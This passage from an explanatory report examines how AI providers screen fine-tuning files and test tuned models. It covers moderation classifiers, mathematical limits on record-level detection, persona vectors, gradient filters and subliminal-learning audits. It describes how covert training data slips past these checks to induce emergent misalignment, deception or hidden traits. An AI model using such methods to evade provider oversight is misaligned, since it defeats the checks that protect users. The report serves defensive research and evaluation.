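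These figures probably overstate how well the classifier would screen customers' files. Average precision falls when harmful items become rarer, even if the classifier is no worse at ranking, and harmful records are presumably rare in most uploads. If the nine-job example had ten times as many harmless jobs, spread over the same scores, AUROC would stay at 0.85 but average precision would drop to 0.60. OpenAI also ran the tests in September 2024 on public data, and the other datasets in its comparison consist largely of tweets, Reddit comments and forum posts, which don't look much like training records. OpenAI acknowledges that such models can score a sentence as more hateful because it mentions a particular demographic group. It says that training on synthetic examples has partly corrected this, but the problem could still affect a customer's file about discrimination law, for example.

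### What each provider publishes about its file check

Microsoft gives the fullest account of its check, which looks for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. The thresholds are the same for all customers, who can't change them, even by configuring content filters for their own applications. Microsoft runs the evaluation in a private workspace for each customer and does not store the training data for this purpose.

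Microsoft does not publish the severity level at which a job fails, or how many records must reach it. Its tools for testing AI applications label content as very low, low, medium or high risk, but Microsoft doesn't link the file check to any of these levels. The check also covers only four categories, which don't include fraud, malware, insecure code or bad medical advice. Even a perfect classifier for these categories would therefore pass most of the datasets that cause emergent misalignment.

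OpenAI publishes less about how it screens uploaded files. *Supervised fine-tuning* explains how the company tests the finished model, but gives no categories, threshold or tolerance for the file itself. The best public clue is the rejection message that a developer copied into *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. According to the message, the file "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", or else attempts to create a model whose outputs would violate them. "Too many" implies that OpenAI tolerates some. The second ground sounds like a judgement about what the file would teach a model, which would go beyond scoring single records, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it makes that judgement.

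Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts models from several companies on a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* includes an error for jobs that "automated tests" have flagged as possibly inconsistent with the licence terms of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. AWS tells the customer to remove anything that conflicts with Anthropic's usage policies and to contact support if the error persists, but it doesn't describe the tests. The other data errors listed concern format and length, and AWS's *How do I resolve errors when I fine-tune models on Amazon Bedrock?* covers only access, formatting and similar technical faults. For Amazon's own Nova models, AWS's *Data preparation* recommends tools that catch formatting mistakes. Its *Responsible use* lists content that Nova moderates, including malware and some kinds of misinformation, but does not mention the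 files customers upload for tuning.

Google's public guides describe no check for harmful content. Google Cloud's *Prepare supervised fine-tuning data for Gemini models* covers the file format and recommends starting with 100 examples and putting quality far ahead of quantity. Google Cloud's step-by-step tuning guide includes an optional evaluation of the finished model, but the metric in the sample code is fluency.

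The French company Mistral AI similarly lists only format requirements for the data in *Text & Vision Fine-tuning*, a guide it now files under "deprecated". The guide says a job must move from "queued" to "validated" before training can start. Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) reserves the right to use customers' input, including fine-tuning data, for moderation and abuse monitoring. But the policy doesn't cover personal data that customers process in the course of business, and most fine-tuning is probably done for business. Mistral keeps fine-tuning data until the customer deletes it or closes the account, while it normally keeps ordinary requests for 30 days. It could therefore re-examine old files after learning of a new kind of attack, but it doesn't say that it does.

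Google and Mistral may well run checks that they don't describe. They have a decent reason to keep quiet, since a hostile customer could learn from a published threshold exactly what will pass. Publishing an overall detection rate and false positive rate would reveal much less, but none of the five companies gives either figure in these documents. Outsiders therefore have to judge the checks from researchers' experiments and customers' complaints.

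### Files that providers seem to reject wrongly

The complaints are anecdotes. Developers whose files are accepted have no reason to post, other readers can't inspect the rejected data, and a developer may be wrong about whether a file complies with policy. The complaints are still worth reading because they are nearly the only public evidence of how the file checks affect ordinary customers.

Several developers report that OpenAI rejected files in which its public moderation tool had found little or nothing wrong. The developer who posted the rejection message had run every record through the tool first. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another developer describes lowering the flagging threshold to 0.001, which should flag almost anything slightly suspicious, and still getting no flags. OpenAI accepted that file for GPT-3.5 but blocked it for GPT-4.1 mini and other newer models. In *Fine-tuning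 blocked by moderation system*, a third developer filtered a file using the same 0.001 threshold and then removed some lines about politics by hand. OpenAI accepted the file after these cuts had reduced it from 120 records to 15.

*Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs* describes two jobs run at the same time on the same data, except that one file labeled the standing instructions "system" and the other labeled them "developer". One job finished and the other failed the moderation check, which the author suspected was a bug. If the account is accurate, either this trivial difference in format or randomness in the check changed the result.

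The most likely explanation for most of these cases is that OpenAI uses something other than its public tool, perhaps with different rules for different models. If so, a customer cannot find out in advance whether a file will pass, and can only remove records and try again.

Some customers need the content that the classifier looks for. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked Microsoft's help forum about a file that had failed because of 70 violent records. Her organisation needed those records to build its own classifier. Microsoft had approved the organisation to change the content filters on models in use, but that approval did not apply to the training check. Nobody had posted an answer. This is one unverified case, but it fits Microsoft's statement that customers can't adjust the thresholds.

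AWS writes on its public-sector blog that safety mechanisms on models in use can't distinguish malicious intent from a legitimate need. Its examples are health-care staff processing notes from crisis interventions, moderation platforms analysing users' reports, and police analysts reviewing threats. The same problem could arise with uploaded files, since all of these users could plausibly want a fine-tuned model and a classifier could flag their training data as harmful.

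One remedy is to approve customers individually. AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) describes a scheme in which organisations with an approved business case can adjust Nova's settings for safety, sensitive content, fairness and security, but can't switch off protections for children and privacy. Providers could do the same for training files. They would then be trusting the customer's account of itself, so they would need to examine the finished model more carefully.

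### Four ways past the classifier

Researchers have documented four broad ways that harmful training data can pass a record-level check. The records can carry a hidden meaning that the model learns to decode but the classifier doesn't detect. Harmless records can combine to teach something that none of them contains. A small share of harmful records can sit in a large, otherwise ordinary file. Finally, the bad behaviour can depend on a trigger that a classifier treats as ordinary text.

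Each of these methods exploits a different part of the procedure. If a record's harmful meaning is hidden, the classifier scores it wrongly, and Youstra and colleagues note that such records can get past human reviewers as well as standard filters. If records are harmful only in combination, scoring them one at a time can't detect the harm, however good the classifier is. A dataset with a small share of harmful records can pass because the procedure tolerates some. A trigger matters mainly after training, because it hides the finished model's harmful behavior from tests that don't include the trigger.

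Egler and colleagues tested a standard moderation tool, OpenAI's public one, on their eight covert datasets, which together cover all four methods. The tool flagged no records in most of the datasets. The two with the most flags both contained records from HelpSteer, a harmless public dataset in which the tool flagged 10.75% of records. One of the flagged passages was a reflection on death and why people fear it.

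In one of those two files, ten of the thousand records were harmful and the rest came from HelpSteer. The tool flagged none of the harmful records. Flagging the same number of records at random would have caught one of them on average, so the tool did slightly worse than chance on this file. That isn't surprising, because the harmful records contained no toxic language. A larger tolerance would have let the file through. A smaller one would have rejected it because of the flagged HelpSteer records, and would have rejected the harmless version too.

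Egler and colleagues trained the models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so all eight datasets also passed whatever check OpenAI applied at the time. The researchers picked attacks from the literature and confirmed that each one worked before including it, so the result does not estimate how often covert files get through in general. It does confirm that all four methods can succeed against a real provider. It also makes the problem behind the developers' complaints look worse, because OpenAI accepted files in which its public tool flagged about a tenth of the records, while other customers report rejections of files in which the tool flagged none.

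Even careful filtering by a well-meaning customer may not prevent harmful output. *Usage policy violations with fine-tuned model* describes a customer who ran every prompt in a dataset through OpenAI's moderation tool before training. The tuned model still occasionally produced violent or discriminatory text, and the customer suspected that the tool had missed some abusive records. That could be right, but ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's restraint even when the data contains no abusive records.

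A provider could fix some of these misses. Moderation tools pass insecure code because they aren't trained to look for security flaws, but software that does this already exists. A provider could also build a classifier for subtly wrong medical advice, though that would be harder. Each new classifier would add false alarms and cover only a subject the provider had thought of.

Other misses look more fundamental. In *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (2025), Davies, Winsor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, argued that no check of single records can be sufficient. They built attacks in which no single training record or later exchange with the tuned model was suspicious. Nor would a language model have assigned the text an unusually low probability. The attacks worked on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They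 also got past a stronger monitoring system that the researchers had designed, which did catch other fine-tuning attacks.

The attacks got the model to answer harmful multiple-choice questions. Picking the right option conveys far less than writing out instructions, so the demonstration doesn't establish that a customer could get as much help this way as from a model that has lost its refusals. It is still strong evidence that the defence can fail, because none of the records contained anything harmful for even a better classifier to detect.

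### The limit on any test of single records

A short piece of mathematics explains why. Researchers have mostly used it in the debate over whether software can tell AI-written text from human writing, but it applies to any two sources of text. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) introduces it by imagining each source as a lottery over all possible texts. Here, let $P(x)$ be the chance that a record drawn from a harmless file is $x$, and let $Q(x)$ be the chance that a record drawn from a covert file is $x$. The total variation distance between the two is

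$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \lvert P(x) - Q(x) \rvert.$$

It is 0 if the two sources produce every record equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same record.

Any test of single records amounts to a list $A$ of the records that it would flag. Its detection rate per record is $Q(A)$, the chance that a record from a covert file is on the list, and its false positive rate is $P(A)$. The difference between them is

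$$Q(A) - P(A) = \sum_{x \in A} \bigl(Q(x) - P(x)\bigr) \le \sum_{x:\,Q(x) > P(x)} \bigl(Q(x) - P(x)\bigr) = \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The inequality holds because the best possible list contains exactly the records that are more common in covert files. Leaving one of them out reduces the difference, and adding any other record can't increase it. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) gives the same result for AI-written text, where a detector's power exceeds its false positive rate by at most the total variation distance.

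Suppose for simplicity that there are only three kinds of record. Harmless files contain 50% of kind A, 30% of kind B and 20% of kind C. Covert files contain 48%, 28% and 24%. The distance is 0.04. The best test flags every record of kind C, and it catches 24% of covert records and 20% of harmless ones. If a record is equally likely to come from either source, the lowest achievable error rate, by the formula in *Who Wrote This?*, is

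$$\frac{1 - \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{2} = 48\%,$$

when tossing a coin would be wrong 50% of the time. AUROC has a ceiling too. Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, quote it as $\tfrac12 + \mathrm{TV} - \tfrac12\mathrm{TV}^2$, which comes to about 0.54 here. More training data or a better model can bring a real classifier closer to these limits but can't take it past them.

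A provider can't identify a covert file by counting flags if the classifier flags harmless and covert records at the same rate. If that rate is 1%, a harmless file and a covert file of 5,000 records each will both produce about 50 flags. If the records are independent, chance will usually move each count up or down by seven or so. No limit on the number of flags can separate the two files, and larger files don't help because both counts grow at the same rate. Lowering the classifier's threshold to 0.001, as some developers did, would flag many more records in both files, but it still wouldn't separate them if the classifier scores the two kinds of record alike.

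### Why the limit does not cover the whole file

The argument is strong only when covert records closely resemble harmless ones, and in many real cases they may not. An expert can see the flaw in insecure code, and text with a hidden meaning can look odd. The attacks by Davies and colleagues come closest to the worst case, but they were designed by specialists trying to reach it. Careless customers don't disguise their data, so a failure to catch it is evidence of weak classifiers more than support for the mathematical argument.

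The limit also applies to a verdict on one record, whereas a provider must judge a whole file. Suppose that 1% of the records in a covert file are blatantly harmful and the rest are ordinary. The total variation distance per record is then at most 0.01, so a verdict based on one random record could barely beat chance. But a classifier that catches every blatant record and never flags a harmless one would find 50 in a covert file of 5,000 records and none in a harmless file.

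Small differences add up in the same way. In the example with three kinds of record, a harmless file of 5,000 records would contain about 1,000 of kind C, and a covert file about 1,200. Either count would typically vary by about 30 by chance. A provider that rejected files with more than 1,100 would almost never be wrong, even though its best judgment of any single record is barely better than a guess.

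This was the reply that Chakraborty and colleagues made to Sadasivan and others, who had used the limit to claim that reliable detection of AI-written text was impossible. If the records are independent, the distance between whole collections of $n$ records approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows. Writing $\delta$ for the distance between single records, one standard form of the result is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P^n, Q^n) \ge 1 - e^{-n\delta^2/2}.$$

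With $\delta = 0.04$ and 5,000 records, the distance between files is at least 0.98. With $\delta = 0.01$ and the same number of records, the lower bound falls to 0.22, and reliable detection would take tens of thousands of records. The number needed grows roughly with $1/\delta^2$, so the provider needs about four times as many records to catch a covert file that resembles harmless data twice as closely.

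The reply is correct, but as *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* points out, it assumes that both distributions are known and that the samples are independent. Both assumptions are less safe for a provider than for someone trying to recognise AI-written text. A law firm, a games studio and a hospital upload completely different data, and one honest customer's file might contain 35% of kind C. The provider would have to set its limit high enough to accept that file, and then the covert file with 24% would pass too. Someone trying to recognise AI-written text can ask an AI system for as many samples as they like, but a provider has no such supply of covert files, so it may not know to count kind C.

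Records in a file often share templates and phrases, so 5,000 of them provide less evidence than 5,000 independent records would. But the connections between records may also be what reveals a covert file, as with the ninety answers that all matched Hitler's biography. A test that adds up scores for separate records would miss this pattern even with unlimited data, while a test that compares the records with one another could find it.

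There is also a reason to think that a damaging file must differ from harmless ones somehow. Training a model on the file and then looking for damage is itself a test of the whole file, so the same inequality applies to it. With the same starting model and settings,

$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{covert files}, \text{harmless files}) \ge \Pr(\text{damage} \mid \text{covert}) - \Pr(\text{damage} \mid \text{harmless}).$$

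If 90% of covert files and 5% of harmless ones produced a damaged model, the distance between the two kinds of file would have to be at least 0.85. A customer can make each record look ordinary, but can't make the whole file indistinguishable from harmless data and still expect a different result from training. A provider can't learn from the inequality where the difference lies or how to find it before paying for the training run. The inequality also doesn't help with datasets like Alpaca, which honest customers upload and which still weaken a model's refusals, because files uploaded in good faith then do the same damage as covert ones.

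## Judging the dataset as a whole before training

Unlike most outside researchers, a provider has the base model's weights. It can therefore look for this difference before the full training run by measuring how the model processes the customer's records and estimating what training on them would do. It can check the model's internal activity for signs of a bad trait, compare the file with known harmful data, or train a trial version using little compute. Subliminal data is hard for all of these methods to detect, as is data that teaches a trait nobody thought to check for.

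### Persona vectors and projection difference

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to represent a character trait as a direction inside a model. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Anthropic's software starts from the name and description of a trait, such as sycophancy (insincere flattery), and writes prompts that bring out either the trait or its opposite. It averages the activations over each set of answers and subtracts one average from the other:

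$$v = \bar a_{\text{trait}} - \bar a_{\text{opposite}}.$$

The result, $v$, is the persona vector for the trait. To check that the vector influences behaviour, Anthropic added it to the activations while the model was answering. The model flattered users when the sycophancy vector was added and talked about unethical acts when the "evil" vector was added.

To score a file, the provider takes the customer's answer $y_i$ to each prompt $x_i$ and has the untuned model write its own answer $y_i'$ to the same prompt. It then measures how far the activations $a$ for each answer extend along $v$, scaled to length 1. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula for one record, and averaging it over a file of $n$ records gives the file's projection difference:

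$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v^\top\bigl[a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, y_i')\bigr].$$

Here is an example for sycophancy with three records and invented numbers.

| Request | Customer's answer | Model's own answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on a weak business plan | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Write a birthday toast | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Give a tax deadline | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The average gap is 0.5. The toast is the most flattering of the customer's answers, but the model would have written something similar anyway, so training on it should change little. Nearly all of the score comes from the business plan.

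Anthropic built datasets to induce evil, sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts) in two open models of seven and eight billion parameters. It reports that the method predicted well which trait each dataset would induce. It also tried the method on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models, which is closer to what a provider would see. Records with a high projection difference strengthened the trait more than randomly chosen records did, and records with a low one usually had the opposite effect. This held even after a language model filtered out records that openly showed the trait. The records this filter missed included romantic role-play, which scored high for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions, which promoted hallucination.

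Kowal and colleagues took 142 seconds to score 1,000 records this way. Most of that time was presumably spent generating the model's own answers, since skipping that step cut the total to 57 seconds. At the slower rate, scoring ten million records would take about 16 days, but a provider can estimate the average score from a random sample.

A small group of bad records may also barely affect the average. If 50 records in a file of 5,000 have a gap of 2 and the rest have none, the average is only 0.02. Small groups can matter a lot, so a provider should look at the largest gaps as well as the average. When Kowal and colleagues trained a model on a coding dataset that was half insecure, the model scored about 1 out of 100 for evil. Training on only the records their methods ranked as most influential gave scores about ten times as high. Measuring gaps was also less reliable when the training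 data had little to do with the trait, as with wrong answers to school mathematics problems.

Another weakness of persona vectors is that they can detect false data without showing how much damage it will do. In *Knowingly Wrong* (November 2026), Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues taught Qwen3.6-27B false versions of 12 news facts in two ways. For each fact, one dataset simply asserted the false version, and the other described a consistent world in which it was true. The plain assertion caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. On persona vectors, both kinds of dataset scored higher than true controls for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, but about the same as each other. Persona vectors still did better than content filters. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset, although it caught most of the openly harmful data in the same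 study.

### Comparing records with known harmful ones

Persona vectors measure activations. A gradient is a more direct measure of what training would do to the weights. Let $g(z)$ be the gradient of the loss on record $z$. One small training step on that record changes the weights by $-\varepsilon g(z)$, so it changes the loss on some known harmful answer $h$ by about

$$-\varepsilon\, g(h)^\top g(z).$$

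If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the record makes the harmful answer more likely, even when the two texts share no words or subject.

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method by He, Xia and Henderson that scores each record by how much closer its gradient is to those of harmful answers than to those of refusals. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless-looking records with high scores, attacks on the model succeeded over 70% of the time, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random records. This supports the idea that a few outliers cause much of the loss of refusals after ordinary fine-tuning.

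The main obstacle used to be the computing resources required, because a full gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights. Reddy and colleagues compute gradients only for the last four blocks of layers and compress them to 64 numbers per layer. Using a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, they processed all 939,343 records of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight H100 chips.

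They then removed the 20% of Tulu 3 whose gradients best matched those of 43,469 unsafe answers, and trained three small models on the rest. For Qwen 3 1.7B, this lowered the success rate of one standard attack from 47.7% to 37%. Removing the same number of records chosen by a language-model judge lowered it only to 47.3%. The gradient filter also worked better than the judge on Llama and Olmo models, mostly without a loss of ability.

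These results are useful to a developer cleaning its own data, but less useful to a provider screening a customer's. A ranking always has a top 20%, even in a harmless file, so the provider would still need to know what score counts as dangerous. The records removed from Tulu 3 included arithmetic word problems and simple programming tasks, which honest customers would want to keep.

Reddy and colleagues also tested the method on emergent misalignment. Gradients separated insecure code from secure code with an AUROC of 0.865 in a Mistral model and 0.604 in a Qwen model. But both models had already been trained on insecure code, and they had produced the harmful answers used for comparison. A provider screening a new upload doesn't have a misaligned model or its answers. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the method could trace misalignment to its source after training than that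 it could predict misalignment beforehand.

Comparing activations takes less compute than comparing gradients because it needs no backward pass. Choi and colleagues proposed an early version in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024). They represent each record by the model's activations, find the main direction along which the records vary, and remove those that lie far out along it. This requires no examples of harm, but it assumes that the harmful records are outliers, and there may be no outliers in a file where every record is slightly misaligned in the same way.

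Later methods mostly use reference examples. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) compares each record with a safe set and an unsafe set. *DataShield* (2026) finds a direction that separates compliance from refusal and ranks records by how far they shift the model along it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* instead tracks the weights during training and measures how far they drift in dangerous directions. All three mainly address fine-tuning that weakens a model's refusals. For emergent misalignment, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) mentions a filter by Minegishi and colleagues that removes data close to the model's internal features for toxic content.

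### Trial fine-tunes

A provider can also train a trial model on a sample of the file, or train a cheaper model on all of it, and test the result. The provider doesn't need a theory of what makes data harmful, but it does need tests that would reveal the harm, and these are difficult to design if the harmful behavior appears only in response to a trigger.

A trial would save little on many jobs. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) needed at most 42 minutes on one A100 chip to fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter model. When a job is that short, the provider might as well run all of it and test the model before releasing it. Trials make more sense for very large files and expensive models.

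Sampling is risky when the harm depends on a combination of records. A 10% sample of the file with 90 answers matching Hitler's biography would contain only about nine of them. By the earlier calculation, the odds that the writer is Hitler-like would then be only about one in 94 million. Shortening the training run is also risky, because emergent misalignment tends to appear late in training.

A small model used as a stand-in for the customer's could also pass a test that the customer's model would fail, because larger models tended to become more misaligned in Schreiber and Goldstein's tests (a correlation of 0.67). *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which applies one procedure to eight open models and thirteen datasets, reports that models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers can misbehave in different ways.

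*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of dataset explained more of the variation in outcomes than the choice of model did, which suggests that some information carries over from one model to another. The paper also tested this directly by predicting outcomes for five stronger models from the results of weaker models trained on the same data. Neither a majority vote of the weaker models nor a language model given a table of their results predicted as well as a system that read the data and saw no trial results for it. A bad result in a trial on a weaker model is therefore a good reason to examine a file closely, but a clean result is weak evidence that the file is safe.

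### Forecasting misalignment from the data

The system that did better comes from one of the most thorough attempts so far to predict misalignment from data alone. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned 17 models, using 32 datasets in all, and measured 16 kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. This gave them more than 5,000 questions of the form "Will training this model on this dataset increase this behaviour?" An increase counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless data caused in the same model.

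Their forecaster combines four numbers:

$$\hat p = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1 \alpha + \beta_2 \gamma + \beta_3 B + \beta_4 b).$$

Here $\alpha$ is how often the behaviour increased in other training runs, and $b$ is how often the untuned model already shows it. An AI agent reads part of the file and assigns $\gamma$, a score for how coherently the data pushes towards the behaviour, and $B$ is the highest $\gamma$ across the 16 behaviours. The function $\sigma$ turns the weighted sum into a probability. The fitted formula depends almost entirely on $B$, which is consistent with the toxic persona explanation of emergent misalignment.

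The forecaster had an AUROC of 0.801 on models and datasets it had not seen. Leading language models that read 100 records and gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The forecaster was right 69.7% of the time when the researchers balanced the test so that half the answers were yes. A provider could use forecasts of that quality to decide which files to examine more closely, but not to reject customers.

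Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose records to delete from UltraChat, a public set of conversations that had passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter. On multiple-choice tests of misalignment, models trained on the remaining records did as well as or better than models trained on data cleaned in other ways. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the improvement was within the margin of error. The forecaster learned from multiple-choice results, so it may be better at predicting test answers than behaviour.

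Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found a simpler predictor for files of wrong answers: how implausible the answers are to the untuned model. In mathematics, models trained on slightly wrong answers gave misaligned replies 4% of the time, and those trained on the most absurd answers did so more than 60% of the time. Implausibility and later misalignment were also strongly correlated in trivia, cooking and sports. A provider would need the correct answers to measure implausibility the same way. The finding may matter most to honest customers who update a model with recent facts, because facts that contradict the model's earlier training are also implausible to it.

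### Subliminal data and traits nobody named

Most of these methods need someone to name the trait to look for. A provider can compute a persona vector for sycophancy because sycophancy is a known concern, but it would have no reason to compute one for a love of wolves. Gradient screening likewise needs examples of the harmful behaviour. Chen and colleagues leave unknown kinds of misbehaviour to future work, though they suggest that $B$ might help to detect them.

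An agent that reads subliminal data, such as lists of numbers, will find nothing in it. A trial on a cheaper model will often miss the trait too, because the trait passes much more reliably between models with the same starting weights. Given the theory of subliminal learning, gradient screening might work, but the provider would have to compute the gradients on the customer's base model. The method uses little compute when it runs on a small substitute model, but that would probably lose the signal.

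Wang, Xu and colleagues tested a method directly on subliminal data. They ran the file through the untuned model and averaged the activations at the end of each record. They then added a multiple of that average to the model's activations while it answered test questions, such as what its favourite animal is. This took about a fifth as much computing time as fine-tuning. For Qwen3-14B, they reported how often the model named each favourite.

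| Favourite | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The method got the direction right in three of four cases, but it badly underestimated the shift towards Reagan and predicted that the preference for New York would rise when it almost vanished. The researchers tried several strengths for the added activations and reported the best result, but a provider would struggle to choose the best strength without knowing the outcome. The provider also has to know what to ask, and the method might do worse on a mix of biased and unbiased sources, because every record in the biased files came from a biased source.

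Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, get around that last problem. When a teacher model has written the data under a hidden instruction $s^*$, they search for the instruction that would best explain the data. For any candidate instruction $s$, the expected loss of the untuned model on the file is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathbb{E}_x\, H\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\bigr) + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\bigr).$$

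The first term is the randomness in the teacher's answers, which doesn't depend on $s$. The second measures how much the model's predictions under $s$ differ from the teacher's, and it is zero when $s = s^*$. So with enough data, the hidden instruction gives the lowest loss, even if the answers are only numbers.

Nobody can try every possible instruction, so a method called SALVE first uses gradients to find a "soft prompt", a set of 128 vectors that works like an instruction but doesn't correspond to words. It then prompts the model to put the soft prompt into words, building the text sentence by sentence and keeping the versions that make the file most probable. On number lists from Qwen2.5-7B teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method of the same type succeeded in 7, and seven other techniques failed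 in every run.

SALVE also worked on diluted files, roughly whenever enough biased data remained to change the student's behaviour. It was much less reliable when the researchers had biased the teacher by altering its activations rather than by instructing it. It sometimes named the animal when ordinary training on the file would have had almost no effect. These cases would look like false alarms to a provider, but they may not be, because small changes to the training method made the preference appear.

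SALVE outputs a readable description, so the provider doesn't have to name a trait in advance. Hu and colleagues tested it on records that other software had selected from real preference data to covertly teach sycophancy or misalignment. For most of the models they tried, at least one of three runs produced a text from which an AI auditor could usually guess the trait. Randomly selected data almost always produced bland texts. Nobody has published a false positive rate for ordinary customers' files. For those files, SALVE should mostly describe the legitimate purpose of the job, and someone would have to judge whether anything else was there.

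SALVE also takes a lot of compute. With the usual settings, it tests 768 candidate texts on 256 records each, or about 197,000 evaluations, in addition to finding the soft prompt. Training the student took ten passes over 10,000 records, so SALVE and the training probably take similar amounts of compute.

Two other approaches also work without naming the trait, but they need more than a single file of prompts and answers. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) list the internal features that differ most between preferred and rejected answers, so their method works only for preference data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) compares the weight changes from training on several datasets by the same teacher. It assumes that a hidden trait affects the weights in much the same way each time, while the datasets' other content varies.

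Some subliminal traits may escape every check of the data. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, predicted transfer almost perfectly in a small digit-recognition network (AUROC 0.997) by comparing the student's first training step with the change that gave the teacher its trait. This method requires access to the teacher, which a provider usually lacks, and it did not work on language models. In one of Madl's experiments, sycophancy passed to the student at about 63% of the teacher's strength, even though the training excluded the words that signal agreement or correction, and four audits failed to detect it. For traits like this, Madl recommends controlling where training data comes from. A provider could begin by asking customers which model, if any, wrote the answers in their data.

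## Testing the finished model before release

A trait that can't be detected by reading the training file may still show in the finished model's answers. Providers therefore question the model after training and withhold it if too many answers are bad. OpenAI and Microsoft both describe tests whose categories and pass marks the customer can't change.

### The tests at OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI says it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, and its guide to supervised fine-tuning lists 13 categories. Nine share names with categories in its moderation tool and cover hate, threats, self-harm, sexual content, violence and illicit acts. The other four are advice, propaganda, sensitive data and highly sensitive data. OpenAI defines each of these four only as content of that type that violates its policies. Each category has a preset pass threshold, which OpenAI doesn't publish. If too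 many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category failed. It also advises customers to run their own evaluations.

Customers have posted event logs from OpenAI's fine-tuning service on the company's forum. In *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* (2026), training took 47 minutes, after which the service created the model and began evaluating it against OpenAI's usage policies. Error messages in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* show that the "refusals_v3" test runs category by category. Judging by its name, the test mostly measures whether the model still declines harmful requests. In the logged job, the test crashed on every attempt and the job failed, so OpenAI apparently prefers to withhold a model that it can't test. That is safer, but it delays honest customers. Several other customers reported the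 same crash with harmless data, and *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again* describes a recurrence later in the year.

Microsoft simulates a conversation with the finished model and checks the answers for the same four kinds of harm it screens for in the training file. If the rate of harmful answers exceeds an "acceptable rate", which Microsoft doesn't publish, it blocks deployment. It then names the categories of harm and doesn't charge for the training. According to its data-privacy guide, Microsoft logs only whether the model is "deployable or not deployable". This protects the customer's privacy but discards the scores that would show whether a model passed narrowly.

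The evaluation uses Azure's standard risk and safety metrics, which Microsoft also offers customers for testing their own applications. In the customer version, one GPT-4o model writes hostile prompts and another labels the answers. Microsoft acknowledges that this version works best in English, covers only some groups and topics, and can label severely violent content as low risk. Microsoft compared the automatic labels with human ones on 500 English texts for each type of risk and found closer agreement on self-harm and sexual content than on violence and hate. If the check on fine-tuned models works the same way, it may test a model for Portuguese-speaking customers less well than one for English speakers.

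### Behaviours that neither list covers

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* introduces EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviours with about 400 test items each. Comparing these behaviours with the two providers' published categories shows which ones the categories leave out.

| Behaviour in EMERGE | OpenAI's categories | Microsoft's categories |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive content | Hate, threats | Hate |
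| Discrimination | Hate, in part | Hate and unfairness |
| Dangerous content | Illicit acts, self-harm, violence | Violence, self-harm |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear risks | Probably illicit acts | None by name |
| Hostility to humanity | Only if violent | Only if violent |
| Deception | None | None |
| Hallucination | None | None |
| Sycophancy | None | None |

OpenAI's "propaganda" category would probably catch praise for Nazi ideology, and its "advice" category might catch dangerous medical suggestions, depending on the policy behind it. A model that calmly argues for AI to rule over people is harder to categorize, because OpenAI defines hate by race, religion, gender and similar characteristics, and does not include hatred of humanity as a whole.

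Deception is probably the most serious gap. In EMERGE's tests of eight open models, deception changed more than any other behaviour for nine of the thirteen training datasets. Chemical, biological and nuclear risks changed least. One recent model, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed on any behaviour, possibly because the adapter covered little of its unusual architecture. A provider could add a deception test but would struggle to choose a pass mark, because the models already gave deceptive answers to 46% to 70% of the deception items before fine-tuning.

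OpenAI's test seems to let misaligned models through. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code through OpenAI's service and were then able to question the resulting models, so OpenAI had not blocked them. Unless the researchers had an exemption, those models passed the test. A test of refusals would probably miss such models, since they still refuse most harmful requests.

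### A verdict that changed

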